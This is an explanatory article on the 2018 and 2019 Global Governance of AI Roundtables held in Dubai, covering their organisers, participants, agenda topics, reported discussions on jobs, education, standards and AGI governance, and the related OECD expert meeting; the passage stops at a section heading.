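# The 2019 Global Governance of AI Roundtable in Dubai and Its Report

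## The first roundtable in 2018 and what it left to the second

The Global Governance of AI Roundtable (GGAR) was an invitation-only meeting about how governments, companies and international bodies should steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. It was held in Dubai, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), on 10 February 2018 and 10 February 2019, in connection with a large annual conference, the World Government Summit. The second meeting was bigger, with 250 participants according to the World Government Summit's *Governance of A.I. Roundtable* page, and had fourteen topics on its agenda. That same week, experts also met in Dubai to draft principles on AI for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. The organisers presented the 2019 roundtable as a continuation of the first, and much of its purpose is clear only from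 what the 2018 participants had and had not settled.

The summit is a conference on the future of government. It has taken place in the UAE every year since 2013, according to the UAE government's *Towards a Future of Responsible AI* (2025). Zawya's *Artificial Intelligence can be a driver of job growth* (2018) named the ruler of Dubai, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, as the summit's patron that year. The programme of the World Government Summit (2018) included Narendra Modi, the prime minister of India; Christine Lagarde, then head of the International Monetary Fund; Robert De Niro; and the musician will.i.am. It also included several sessions on AI.

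Omar Sultan Al Olama hosted the roundtable as both the UAE's minister for AI and the summit's managing director. TradeArabia's *World Government Summit to host AI forum* (2018) reported that the UAE became the first country with a minister for AI on 19 October 2017. Al Olama had previously worked on long-range planning in the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Future, according to *HE Omar Sultan Al Olama*, a biography from the business school INSEAD.

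He organised the meeting with The Future Society, which describes itself as an independent non-profit and was based at the Harvard Kennedy School in 2018. The group has described its role in different ways. In a 2018 press release, *UAE Hosts World's First International Forum on Global Governance of AI*, it wrote of an invitation to "contribute to the organization and deliberations". In a later workshop proposal to the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly United Nations meeting on internet policy, it wrote that it had led the organisation of the meeting and that the minister had commissioned the work. Both accounts may be true, but the commission matters for reading what came out of the meeting, because the group was working for a government with an AI strategy to promote.

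### The meeting of 10 February 2018

The first roundtable was a one-day event, scheduled from nine to five on the Saturday before the main conference opened. The summit's programme lists it as a "Global A.I. Governance Workshop", while the press release and the newspapers used "Global AI Governance Forum". The organisers wanted it to produce policy recommendations and a roadmap that countries around the world could eventually adopt.

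The organisers invited scientists, officials, regulators, investors, company executives and people from think tanks and international organisations. According to their planning paper for the second roundtable, the 2018 group also included philosophers, economists, lawyers and physicians. The paper is reproduced in *Informe que presenta el Comisionado Javier Juárez Mojica, respecto a su participación* (Juárez Mojica, 2019), an official report by a commissioner of Mexico's telecommunications regulator. Futurism, a technology news site, named some of the participants, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the investor Jaan Tallinn, Francesca Rossi of IBM, Anima Anandkumar of Amazon, and people from Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI. Jessica Cussins took part for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, according to its *FLI February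 2018 Newsletter* (2018). Futurism also listed officials from eight countries, including France, Russia, Singapore and the UAE, but made clear that the list was incomplete. It did not include the United States or China, whose absence from a meeting on global rules would be a serious gap.

Sources disagree about how many people attended. The Future Society's press release said "almost 100", from more than 20 countries. The UAE government's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031* gives "over 100 leading experts", as does The Future Society's proposal to the Internet Governance Forum, in a passage that otherwise repeats the press release nearly word for word. Futurism reported more than 50 leading experts, but that is a minimum and may exclude officials and others whom the reporter did not count as AI experts, so it need not conflict with the other figures. "Almost 100" is probably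 the best estimate, because it comes from the organisers' own announcement of the event and they had no obvious reason to understate the turnout.

The participants discussed the use of AI in transport, healthcare, energy, finance and the legal system. They did at least some of this work in committees. Nicolas Economou, who heads a company that builds AI systems for lawyers, chaired the one on AI in the law. The Future Society named these fields in its release but gave no conclusions about them. The main source on the discussions is a pair of articles by Futurism, which had exclusive access. Futurism's staff also moderated sessions at the summit, so it was not a detached observer. Its readers could not check who had argued what, because the meeting was closed and remarks from it were not for attribution.

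With those cautions, the articles show where participants disagreed. Participants thought governments were too slow, and one proposed that every country appoint a minister for AI, as the host had done. Others called this a slippery slope and asked why DNA should not have a minister too. They preferred narrower measures, such as public money to encourage useful work. But some feared that incentives would speed up development and leave governments with even less oversight, which was the problem they had come to solve. Someone then suggested giving everyone full open access to AI so that no one would have an advantage, and was told that this would also help people with bad intentions. The compromise was that governments would reward only certain tasks and open up only certain things, but it did not settle who would choose them. Futurism called the AI minister the most intuitive answer, though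 given the earlier objections, it is unclear whether participants agreed.

The participants agreed more on whether to ban research. They thought history showed that nobody can stop scientific progress and that banned work continues out of sight. According to Futurism, they therefore recommended that governments reward the research that offers the most benefit for the least risk, and that governments invest heavily in AI themselves to keep pace with companies and anticipate problems. Their reading of history is too strong, since bans on human cloning, for example, seem to have held so far. Heavy public investment would also accelerate AI development, which is hard to reconcile with the worry about its speed.

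Al Olama told the participants that the last threat this consequential had led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, and that the stakes were now higher. Yet the day ended with what Futurism called "few clear answers", and hopes for concrete steps then rested on the report the organisers were to compile from the day's discussions.

### The summary report and its four layers

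That report was the *Summary Report - Dubai Global Governance of AI Roundtable*. The best available account of it is the digest in the planning paper that Juárez Mojica reproduced. The digest is all headings and bullet points, so it gives the organisers' conclusions without their arguments. The organisers grouped the conclusions under four "key insights": a system of governance, human intervention, measurement, and tools for governing.

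The system of governance is the most developed of the four. The organisers held that rules for AI must rest on human values and that values change, so they divided governance into four layers, from the most general to the most specific. The table sets out the layers as the digest describes them. The example in the right-hand column is illustrative and does not come from any roundtable document.

| Layer | What it contains | Illustration: a bank uses AI to decide on loans |
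|---|---|---|
| Central values | The equality of human beings in fundamental rights, dignity and freedom to flourish | Every applicant has the same standing |
| General principles | Ethics | A bank should not refuse someone because of sex or ethnic origin, and should be able to give its reasons |
| Public policy instruments | Norms and legislation | A law forbids such discrimination and entitles refused applicants to an explanation |
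| Implementation-level instruments | Standards, codes of practice and technical controls | A standard sets a test for gaps between groups; a code of practice makes a named employee responsible for reviewing refusals; the software halts automatic refusals if the gap grows too wide |

Separating the layers helps when technology changes or countries disagree. If the bank buys a newer AI system, the old test may stop working. Engineers would then have to revise the standard, but the legislature would not have to change the law. If two countries disagree about whether a bank may take an applicant's age into account, they can write different laws and still share the central value. The organisers wanted norms that would be effective "yet culturally adaptable", which a layered scheme allows. In its proposal to the Internet Governance Forum, The Future Society similarly distinguished "hard law", meaning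 regulation, from "soft law", such as industry guidelines and technical standards. It argued that AI needs both because they take effect on different timescales and involve different communities.

This kind of scheme sorts rules into layers, but it does not show how to get from one layer to the next. Suppose the engineers in the example have to decide what equal treatment of men and women means in numbers. It could mean that the bank approves both at the same rate, or that the men and women it approves repay at the same rate. If the two groups differ in income, the bank often cannot achieve both, and a belief in human equality does not settle which to choose. If the law does not settle it either, the people writing the standard will make a decision about values in the layer that elected politicians are least likely to examine.

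On human intervention, the organisers called some level of human agency essential, but said the right degree would vary with the type of AI system and over time. They also said societies needed preparation for widespread use of AI. The call for human agency commits a government to rather little. A loan officer approving every decision would satisfy it, and one checking a sample once a month might too.

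They wanted measures of how well AI works that people without technical training could understand, and measures of its effects that covered citizens' well-being as well as gross domestic product. The host, the UAE government, was not yet taking that approach, at least in choosing where to apply AI. Its national strategy named economic gains as a core reason for its choice of priority industries and estimated that automation could add 335 billion dirhams to the country's output.

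The last group of conclusions was a list of tools:

- regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator lets firms try out a new technology under supervision before general rules apply to it
- data exchanges, through which people could control how others use their data, and which would also give AI systems larger and more varied pools of data to draw on
- evaluations of AI systems with government sponsorship, to put the testing on a sound scientific footing
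- government services that use AI to give citizens easier access to information

The organisers also mentioned digital identity as a case to consider, without elaborating in the digest. Several of these tools suited the UAE. In its strategy, the government wanted to make the country a test bed for AI, planned a data-sharing programme, and aimed to contribute to the international debate by linking abstract discussion to practical pilots. The documents don't show whether the roundtable shaped these plans or was shaped by them.

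### Unfinished business

The organisers recommended five subjects for further study. Education covered training policymakers and citizens in the risks of AI and redesigning school systems. Trust concerned how to build confidence in AI applications in fields such as medicine, law and finance. Privacy was about balancing the protection of personal data against the need to open it up for vital services. Competence concerned how to make sure that the people who deploy AI systems have the right skills. Bias covered how to understand, measure, prevent and correct unfair patterns in what algorithms produce. These are mostly problems that arise when an organisation adopts AI. The organisers did not include the larger fears that Futurism heard at the roundtable, such as whether people could ever take power back from a truly sentient AI.

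In the first insight, the organisers wrote that a viable system required understanding which actors have the legitimacy to create governance from collective values, and they asked how many values, and which, the world should uphold. The digest answers neither question. It does offer human equality as a central value, but people can widely agree on a value that broad because it settles so few cases.

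The question of legitimacy also applied to the roundtable. About a hundred people had met in private, at one government's invitation, to draw up a roadmap for all the others. One attendee, hopeful that the field was still small enough to manage, told Futurism that "we see the same faces at all these conferences." The same remark could also be a reason for doubt. Still, there were few alternatives. Diplomatic Courier's *Governing the Ascent of Artificial Intelligence* described international cooperation on the subject as insufficient and counted the Dubai roundtable among a handful of laudable beginnings.

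The organisers nevertheless became more ambitious. In the planning paper that Juárez Mojica attached, they set the roundtable three objectives: to gather information on AI and AI policy, to turn that information into a framework and guidelines for the UAE and then other governments to use, and to serve as "the world's authoritative forum" on AI governance. They wanted the 2019 solutions to be more practical and easier to implement than those of 2018.

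The UAE government looked to other governments and international bodies for authority. Its AI office was working with the OECD, UNESCO (the United Nations agency for education, science and culture) and the engineers' association IEEE to choose experts and themes for the second meeting. The meeting's working groups were then to present their results to a panel of ministers. The government also hoped for a permanent intergovernmental panel on AI, which it described as the roundtable's "natural evolution". President Emmanuel Macron of France had proposed such a panel in March 2018, modeled on the one that assesses climate science.

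## Who took part in 2019, how they prepared and the fourteen topics

The second roundtable was almost certainly bigger than the first, but the usual figure of 250 participants is uncertain because sources disagree about which event it describes. The World Government Summit gave it for the roundtable alone, as did Havrda (2019) in *Takeaways from the World Government Summit 2019*. Havrda directed AI policy at GoodAI, a research company in Prague, and chaired one of the discussions. Emirates 24/7 (2019), a Dubai news site, reported around 250 experts at the whole Global A.I. Governance Forum. The summit used that name for a series of AI meetings that week, including the roundtable, though some people used it for the roundtable alone.

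Emirates 24/7 published its report on 9 February, the day before the roundtable, so its figure cannot be a count of who attended. Both versions may still be roughly right, because some people went from one meeting to the next. Juárez Mojica, the Mexican telecommunications commissioner, attended the OECD's meeting and one between UNESCO and the IEEE before he joined the roundtable. But if 250 was the total for the week, the roundtable had at most that many people, so it is safer to treat the figure as a rough upper limit.

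The organisers do not appear to have published a list of participants. Fourteen names come from accounts by people who attended, from their employers, and from one notice written beforehand:

- from companies: Marek Havrda of GoodAI; Daniel Faggella, who founded the market research firm Emerj; Valentino Pacifici of Sana Labs, which makes learning software; Katryna Dow of Meeco, which helps people manage their personal data; and Rob McCargow of the consultancy PwC
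- from research: the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber; Brent Barron of the Canadian research organisation CIFAR; and Sarah Dillon of the University of Cambridge
- from non-profits, associations and unions: Richard Mallah and Jessica Cussins Newman of the Future of Life Institute; Mina J. Hanna of the IEEE; and Christina J. Colclough of UNI Global Union, a federation of service workers' unions
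- from investment: Jaan Tallinn
- from government: Javier Juárez Mojica

Havrda thanked six of these people for contributing to his session. Emerj (2019) named Tallinn, Schmidhuber and Mallah, and mentioned others from OpenAI, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, Oxford, Stanford and Berkeley without naming them. Kumar (2019), in *FLI February, 2019 Newsletter*, listed Mallah and Cussins Newman. Both had also attended in 2018, as had Tallinn. Dillon's attendance is less certain, because the University of Cambridge published its notice that she would chair a group, *Dr Sarah Dillon to Chair Expert Group on Narratives of Artificial Intelligence*, before the meeting.

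Only one of these fourteen participants was a public official, and nearly all worked in Europe or North America. They are a small and skewed sample of the 250 who took part, because they include only people who wrote publicly about the meeting or whom those writers mentioned. Officials from Asia or Africa may have attended but not blogged about it. A similar balance among all 250 would have been poor for a meeting that wanted to guide governments everywhere, but without a full list, nobody can work out the actual balance by region, sector or sex.

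### Objectives and preparation

The organisers' planning paper added some detail to the roundtable's three objectives. One was to gather information, and the organisers noted that AI research and use were spread unevenly and that governments were trying quite different responses. Another was to be the world's authoritative forum, which they thought required annual meetings and long-term goals.

The remaining objective had a clause on who would use the framework and guidelines, which put the UAE first, "as a pioneer in the field of AI governance". Havrda repeated the three objectives almost word for word, but without that clause. He may have shortened the text, or the organisers may have revised it.

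The clause matters because experts who advise one government on its policies are doing ordinary consultancy, which other governments can copy or ignore. The World Government Summit's page about the roundtable described something larger, a framework "with international legitimacy". The University of Cambridge went further and wrote of an "aligned Global Strategy". Other governments would have little reason to accept such a strategy if they had no part in writing it. The closest the organisers came to giving them a part was the plan to present the results to a panel of ministers.

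To make the 2019 results more practical than those of 2018, the organisers planned about four months of preparation:

1. In October 2018, participants would join a welcome call while the organisers began compiling research papers.
2. From November, the organisers would hold a first round of calls, with a call for each topic. Experts would contribute to the background papers and identify the most pressing questions.
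3. In December and January, a second round of calls would turn to practical preparation for the day in Dubai, and the organisers would finish the papers.
4. In February 2019, the participants would meet in Dubai.

The background papers were a sensible idea. Engineers, lawyers and officials who have never met can easily spend an hour agreeing on what their terms mean, and a shared text saves some of that time. It also gives its writers a good deal of influence, because they choose which questions to present as open. The first round of calls partly limited that influence, because experts could suggest changes to the drafts.

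Two calls on each of fourteen topics would have meant 28 calls in about three months, including eight for a participant with four topics. Neither Havrda nor Emerj mentions the calls, so it is unclear how many took place or how many people joined.

### The fourteen topics

The organisers sorted the fourteen topics into four tracks, two with four topics and two with three. They asked each participant to choose one topic from each track, according to interest and expertise.

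The rule stopped specialists from spending the whole day on their own subject. A lawyer who chose AI in the courts, for example, also had to choose something from the track on development and international cooperation. But the rule also prevented participants from choosing both the governance of AGI and AI in developing countries, which were in the same track, even though a country with no AI industry might care a great deal about who controls AGI. However, the organisers said they would use the choices only as guidance.

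If 250 people had followed the rule and spread themselves evenly, each topic would have had about 63 people in the larger tracks and about 83 in the smaller ones. Groups of that size are too large for a discussion, which probably explains why, as Havrda reported, the organisers divided the fourteen expert groups into subcommittees.

The planning paper gives only the topics' titles. The explanations in the table follow the usual meanings of the terms and also draw on other sources for the topics on the AI commons, "IP AI" and narratives.

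| Track | Topic | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping the Rise of AI and its Governance | Mapping Current AI Technological Development & Future Trajectories | What AI could already do and where it was heading |
| | The Geopolitics of AI | How AI affects power and rivalry between countries |
| | Agile Governance: Multi-stakeholder Governance for Ethical and Safe AI | Rules that can change quickly, which governments write together with companies, researchers and civic groups |
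| | Interpretable & Explainable AI: What, Why and How | Ways for people to understand why an AI system produced a particular result |
| Governing the Rise of AI in Different Contexts | Governance of the Development of AGI | Who should oversee work towards AI that can do most intellectual work people do, and how |
| | Building Capability for "Smart" Governance of Artificial Intelligence | The skills and tools that officials need, either to regulate AI or to use it themselves |
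| | Governing AI Adoption in Developing Countries | How poorer countries can take up AI on good terms |
| | AI in the Judicial System, Access to Justice, and the Practice of Law | AI in the work of courts and lawyers, and for people who cannot afford a lawyer |
| AI for SDGs and IP AI | From a Data Common to an AI Commons | Sharing the other things that AI projects need as well as data |
| | IP AI: International Cooperation on the Global Governance of AI | A proposed international panel of experts on AI |
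| | AI for SDGs | Using AI to pursue the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals, such as ending poverty |
| Making the AI Revolution Work for Everyone | Safe & Secure AI and Cybersecurity | Preventing accidents with AI systems and attacks on or with them |
| | Managing the Economic & Social Impact of the AI Revolution | Effects on jobs, incomes and daily life |
| | Building Trust in AI & Role of AI Narratives | How stories about AI, in fiction and elsewhere, shape what people think of it |

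"IP AI" in the topic's title almost certainly stood for an intergovernmental or international panel on AI. Two months before the summit, Miailhe (2018), a co-founder of The Future Society, used *AI & Global Governance* to call for an "IPAI", an intergovernmental panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The Government of Canada's *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) used the same four letters. "IP" usually means intellectual property, and the head of the World Intellectual Property Organization did speak at the summit about intellectual property and AI, but the rest of the topic's title is about international cooperation.

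Miailhe wanted the panel to establish an agreed base of facts, as the IPCC had done before governments negotiated the Paris Agreement on climate change. He also reported that critics found the IPCC's statements of certainty imprecise, thought that value judgements affected how it applied them, and considered it insensitive to political and cultural differences. He added that the panel would have to separate serious reports from scaremongering, a sharper problem for AI because much of the writing about it does not go through peer review.

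The host had a stake in this topic, since the UAE government saw a permanent panel as the roundtable's natural evolution. But that plan already had competition when the participants met, because Canada and France had announced in early December 2018 that they would set up a panel themselves. In the Canadian government's outline, published in May 2019, a group of experts from several sectors and disciplines would meet once a year to produce a report, with a steering committee, working groups and an independent secretariat. The Dubai organisers hoped to become much the same kind of body.

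The topic on the commons also had a source outside the roundtable. According to AI Commons' *Events*, a timeline by a group that promotes shared access to AI, the prize organisation XPRIZE and the data-sharing project Ocean Protocol led a proposal for a data commons in May 2018. At the roundtable, AI Commons presented the case for also sharing computing power, algorithms and talent. This extension is reasonable, because a health ministry with millions of medical scans can do little with them if it has no engineers and cannot pay for computers. But a hospital that shares its scans still has them, while an engineer can spend a given hour on only one project. An AI commons that includes talent and computing power therefore needs someone to allocate them and someone to pay for them.

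In their 2018 recommendations, the organisers had linked trust to the need to "foster public acceptance of AI", so they may have thought of frightening stories mainly as an obstacle. Dillon's group on narratives had more open questions, according to the University of Cambridge's notice: whether negative narratives are a concern at all, what fears and values popular stories reveal, and whose stories the public seldom hears. This is the better approach, because some frightening stories about AI may be accurate, and a government that tries to correct them could end up less informed than its citizens.

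### One day instead of two

In the planning paper, the organisers described a two-day programme, provisionally set for 8 to 10 February. The expert groups would meet as committees on one day. The IEEE would run the other, with a presentation of the third version of *Ethically Aligned Design*, its guidance on building AI ethically, and a session on well-being.

The programme of the World Government Summit (2019) lists the roundtable only on Sunday 10 February, from 08:00 to 18:00, by invitation only. An itinerary that Juárez Mojica attached gives the time as 08:30 to 18:30 and the place as the Mina A'Salam hotel. The IEEE's part seems to have become separate meetings within the wider forum, because the programme lists a working group on *Ethically Aligned Design* and an IEEE plenary on the Saturday. It lists no well-being session under the AI forum, though the summit ran a separate series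 on happiness and well-being.

Participants cannot have spent much of the day in small-group discussion. Emerj described dozens of tables over three or four sessions of about an hour each. If 250 people attended and 48 tables were spread evenly over four sessions, each table would have had about 21 people, and each person just under three minutes to speak per session. Juárez Mojica sat at four tables, which fits the plan of four topics per person. Only one of those tables, on building capability for smart governance, had nearly the same title as one of the fourteen topics, so the others were probably subcommittees.

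The new date also had a drawback, because the roundtable now ran through the opening day of the main conference, whereas in 2018 it had taken place before the conference opened. Participants who stayed at their tables missed other events, including a speech by Bruno Le Maire, the French finance minister, on the new challenges of global governance. Ministers held a closed meeting on AI the next morning, from 08:00 to 10:00. If the expert groups did present their results there, they had fourteen hours, mostly at night, to turn the day's conversations into advice ministers could use.

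## What participants reported from the committees, and the 2019 report

Searches of the web and academic databases found no copy of a report on the 2019 roundtable, and no later paper that cites one. The World Government Summit wrote that the roundtable "is developing" a governance framework, which suggests unfinished work. The Future Society's profile on the jobs site Idealist lists both roundtables among the forums it had organised, but mentions no publication from either. The organisers may still have published a report, since the searches did not cover The Future Society's website or the summit's list of publications.

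Two other documents are easy to mistake for the missing report. The 2018 summary report covers only the first meeting, and the UAE government's 2025 white paper records a later roundtable at the same summit.

The results of the 2019 meeting are known only from the accounts of three people who attended. Marek Havrda wrote a post for GoodAI's blog five days after the event. Javier Juárez Mojica reported to the board of his agency on 26 February, and Daniel Faggella wrote an undated piece for Emerj's website. Together they describe at most seven of the dozens of tables. Havrda chaired one, Juárez Mojica sat at four, and Faggella mentioned two, but the one on education may have been one of Juárez Mojica's four.

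All three men also had some reason to make the trip sound worthwhile, since two were writing for company websites and one was accounting for official travel. Their accounts are good evidence that a subject came up, but poor evidence of what most participants thought, or even of what a particular table agreed, because nobody else seems to have written about the same discussion. None mentions a vote or an agreed text.

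### Slowing job losses without regulating jobs

Havrda's subcommittee dealt with gradual economic and social changes due to AI. He had practical experience of regulation from sitting on the board that assesses the impact of new rules for the Czech government, according to an OECD booklet of biographies. Havrda said one of the group's main conclusions was a new view of regulation, in which governments could ease the move to automated production through rules outside the labour market itself. He presented his examples as ideas that the group had discussed or someone had mentioned, not as recommendations.

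Havrda suggested requiring a "human in the loop" for interpersonal services, as a consumer safety measure. This person would take part in what an automated system does or approve its decisions. A company that automated counselling, for instance, would still have to employ counsellors.

How many counsellors the law would keep employed depends on how much of their time it requires. Suppose 100 counsellors each hold 20 one-hour sessions a week. All 100 keep their jobs if the law requires a counsellor in every session. If it only requires a counsellor to spend three minutes reading a summary of each session afterwards, the work falls from 2,000 hours a week to 100, enough for five people.

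The safety justification also limits how long the rule can protect jobs. A regulator who accepts it should require only as much human time as clients' safety needs, and that amount could fall as AI improves. To keep saving jobs after that, a government would have to require human involvement that no longer made anyone safer, and clients would pay for it. The rule could probably slow job losses for a while in services where mistakes are dangerous, but it would be a poor way to protect employment in general.

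Under the more unusual "tax on attention", companies would pay according to how much time users spend on their online products and services. Havrda reasoned that attention is scarce, since people are normally awake for no more than 16 hours a day, and that companies would have to offer more value for each hour they took. He hoped they would do so with both more technology and more human workers.

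The tax would favour some services that employ people. Suppose the rate is 10 cents an hour. A video app that earns 30 cents an hour from advertising would lose a third of its revenue, while an online tutor who charges $20 an hour would lose 0.5 per cent. But revenue per hour is a bad measure of a service's worth to the user. An online casino may earn far more per hour than the video app, so the tax would hardly affect it. A free encyclopedia with no advertising would have to pay the tax out of donations.

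Companies could also respond in ways that Havrda would not have wanted. The video app might show more advertisements to earn more from each taxed hour. A shop whose staff take ten minutes to answer a customer's question online could replace them with a chatbot that takes one. That would save only a cent and a half in tax per question, but the tax would still encourage automation. A government could exempt charities and set different rates for different services, but it would then have to judge the value of each service, which the tax was supposed to make unnecessary.

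The remaining tax proposal would let a company deduct the whole cost of a machine from its taxable profit at once if its investment planning included a clearly defined "people plan". Companies usually have to spread this deduction over the years in which the machine loses value. Havrda did not say what the people plan must contain, but it would presumably set out what happens to staff whose work changes.

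If a machine costs $1 million and the profit tax is 25%, the company deducts $1 million in total either way, which saves it $250,000 in tax. It gains only because it gets the money sooner.

| Year | Tax saved with a deduction over five years | Tax saved with an immediate deduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| 2 | $50,000 | $0 |
| 3 | $50,000 | $0 |
| 4 | $50,000 | $0 |
| 5 | $50,000 | $0 |
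| Total | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Value in year 1, at 5% interest | about $227,000 | $250,000 |

At 5% interest, the immediate deduction is worth about $23,000 more, or 2.3% of the machine's price. At 1%, the gain is less than $5,000. A company that makes no profit gains nothing in the first year, because it has no tax to save.

The $23,000 would not pay for much help to staff. If retraining costs $3,000 a person, it covers seven people. A company whose machine affects 50 employees would have to spend $150,000 to retrain them all, so it would do better to refuse the offer or write a plan that promised very little. The deduction would also make every machine slightly cheaper, including those that replace people, so with weak plans it could speed up the job losses it was meant to soften. The government could reclaim the tax advantage from companies that broke their promises, but that would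 not make companies promise more. In the United States, companies had been able to deduct the full cost of most equipment at once since late 2017 without such a plan, so the condition would have been a new burden there.

Havrda added that new regulation should not harm the competitiveness of businesses. This seriously constrains the human-in-the-loop rule and the attention tax, which both work by raising some companies' costs. He also mentioned privacy requirements and support for the green economy as rules that might help the transition, but did not explain how. He wanted more thought about the quality of jobs and the meaning of human activity, and warned that AI could reduce people's autonomy. Those concerns are a better argument for human involvement than job numbers are, because five counsellors who read summaries all day would still be employed, but their jobs would probably not be very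 good.

### Education

Education is the only subject that all three accounts discuss. Havrda thought that education systems clearly needed profound change but that this was extremely difficult, so governments might have to start with regulatory pressure. His subcommittee used the example of seat belts, which governments made compulsory, and attitudes to road safety changed.

The seat belt analogy is weak because wearing a seat belt is easy to do and easy for police to check, while nobody can describe as simply what a school should do about AI. At the education table that Juárez Mojica (2019) attended, participants thought that new technology in classrooms was not enough and that the concept of education had to be redefined first. If they were right, a government that issued detailed orders early would risk requiring schools to do the wrong thing.

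His table also discussed whether education is the duty of the state alone or of private bodies too. Someone suggested that developed countries could sponsor countries that might be unable to get the new technologies. Faggella told participants about Emerj's research on India, where, according to Emerj, the government was working on automatically translating educational texts into Indian languages. Such translation could reduce the need for sponsorship, because a country could use existing textbooks instead of paying for new ones in each language. Pupils would still need teachers and some way to read the texts.

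Juárez Mojica summarised a financial argument for this from a session on the future of work at the main summit. People need training to find jobs in the new economy, the argument went, because otherwise those still in work would have to pay much higher taxes to support the unemployed, perhaps more than they could afford.

### Standards, cameras and drones

Another of Juárez Mojica's tables, "Political Economy of Standardization", was about who should write technical standards for AI. Participants compared having an authority define a standard with having researchers and companies develop one for the authority to adopt later. He classed both as soft regulation, which goes no further than necessary to avoid holding back innovation.

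The choice is largely between knowledge and accountability. Engineers in companies and universities usually know better than officials what they can measure and build. But large companies can afford to send staff to standards committees for years, while small companies and consumer groups often cannot, so a bottom-up standard may suit the firms that helped write it. A public authority can correct this when it adopts the standard, if its staff understand it well enough to object.

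By Juárez Mojica's account, the table on building capability for smart governance looked at how governments could use AI themselves, rather than at that problem. Participants saw existing applications and considered where else governments could use the technology. He singled out Singapore's smart-city work and a Finnish application for education. He proposed public security, a worry in Mexico, as another use, and said that smart cameras might strengthen safety and the rule of law in cities.

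He recorded no objections to this, though there are obvious ones. Cameras can help the police find a suspect, but the rule of law also depends on what prosecutors and courts do next. A government can also use the cameras to track its critics. This would have been a good case for the further study of privacy that the organisers had recommended in 2018.

His last table was titled "A/IS Infrastructure and Ecosystem" (A/IS stands for autonomous and intelligent systems), but it dealt with civilian drones. Drones would need air traffic controllers, places to land and park, communications equipment and perhaps a new specialised authority. Participants debated who would pay. Juárez Mojica suggested that companies could pay for a licence to fly drones, as they already pay to use radio frequencies such as the 700 megahertz band, and that the fees could go towards the infrastructure.

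This is the most practical proposal in the three accounts, and a sensible one, because the companies that benefit would bear the cost instead of taxpayers who may never order anything by drone. But a flat licence fee would charge a company that flies once a week as much as one that flies a thousand times a day, so a charge per flight would better match the use of landing sites and controllers. The infrastructure also has to exist before many companies will want a licence, so a government would have to advance the money and might not get it back if the drone business stayed small.

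### Plans for the group on AI narratives

Only the plans for Sarah Dillon's expert group on AI narratives are available. The University of Cambridge announced the group's title as "AI Narratives: Underrepresented Narratives". Besides the questions about frightening stories and neglected ones, the group was to ask how technology and narratives influence each other, and how narratives fit into political, economic and geopolitical relationships. Dillon helped lead a research project on these subjects at Cambridge. Havrda listed AI narratives among the issues for discussion at the roundtable, but he did not report what the group said.

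### Artificial general intelligence

Richard Mallah chaired a session on AGI governance. Faggella took part and discussed an Emerj survey of AI researchers, including what they thought was necessary to govern AI successfully. He praised Mallah for thinking through the possibilities but did not say what they were.

Faggella also wrote that conversations about AGI were "still not the primary focus" of AI policy, though the subject was "still on the map" and was gradually reaching policy experts. He thought the growing interest was probably good, because the world would need as many minds as possible if AGI came. He was describing the whole field, so his remarks do not show how much attention AGI received in Dubai, but they are consistent with the organisers' agenda, where AGI was one of fourteen topics.

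Havrda gave AGI more prominence. Two of his three key takeaways from the roundtable concerned it. He did not attribute these takeaways to any committee, so they are best read as his own views.

Havrda called for a much more collaborative effort to build AGI, such as a "CERN for AI". CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which its member states fund jointly. He thought a joint project would let the best minds cooperate under the highest possible security. He also wanted it to include measures and incentives to bring in private efforts, one of which was his own employer.

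A joint project is attractive because companies and countries racing to build AGI may cut corners on safety for fear of losing, while partners would have less reason to. But CERN is an awkward model. Its founding convention requires it to publish its results, which is hard to combine with the highest possible security. It also never had to persuade companies to give up a product that might make them rich. A company that expected to reach AGI first would have the least reason to join, and if it stayed outside, the joint project would just be another competitor. Governments would probably have had to force or pay the leading companies to take part, and Havrda mentioned only incentives.

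The United Nations has since chosen a looser kind of cooperation. According to *Solutions for frontier AI safety*, its General Assembly established a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance in August 2025, and the panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The panel assesses AI rather than building it, so it is closer to the intergovernmental panel that the UAE government wanted than to Havrda's laboratory.

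Havrda also wanted people to start working towards agreements on how to share the benefits of AGI, perhaps through a separate body representing governments, the public, non-profits and businesses. Agreement is easier to reach while nobody knows who will profit, because each party gives up little by promising to share and most of them can expect to gain. Once a winner has emerged, it has a strong reason to refuse. It would also have a reason to break an earlier promise, however, and might by then be powerful enough to do so. GovAI, a research group on AI governance, included a similar proposal in its account of its work in 2019. Under this "windfall clause", companies would commit in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits from AI.

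He also discussed what he called mid-term risks, which fall between AI's immediate risks, such as those to privacy and cybersecurity, and its existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival. He thought experts understood the immediate and existential risks relatively well, but he was less confident about the mid-term ones. Because technology changes faster than regulation, he wanted governments to identify in advance the points at which they would have to act. He probably overstated how well experts understood existential risks, on which they disagreed widely.

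This seems to conflict with advice the psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave at the main summit. In Juárez Mojica's summary, Kahneman concluded that it can sometimes be better to wait for the right information before deciding. The two views are compatible if governments prepare early but decide later. For example, a labour ministry could settle now which figures on lost jobs would lead it to act, and start collecting them, without yet choosing a new tax.

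The IEEE, The Future Society and other organisations seemed to be getting along, but Faggella left Dubai suspecting that they would fight once their recommendations began to influence regulation and one set of ideas started to win. The groups shared some people, which was at least one reason to expect less conflict. Havrda, for instance, contributed to the roundtable, to the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* and to AI4EU, a European AI project, according to the OECD's biography.

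## The OECD's meeting in Dubai and the change of agenda since 2018

The OECD was more successful than the other groups that met in Dubai that week at getting governments to adopt its ideas. Its expert group on AI, AIGO, held its last meeting there on 8 and 9 February 2019, just before the roundtable.

The OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy, which is made up of government delegates, had decided in May 2018 to form the group. According to the background notes to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), more than 50 experts joined, and they met twice in Paris and once at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before they came to Dubai. The OECD's list of the group's members includes delegates from 23 countries, as well as people from companies, unions, universities and civil society. The UAE had a delegate although it was not an OECD member, but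 China, India and all African countries had none.

### What AIGO settled in Dubai

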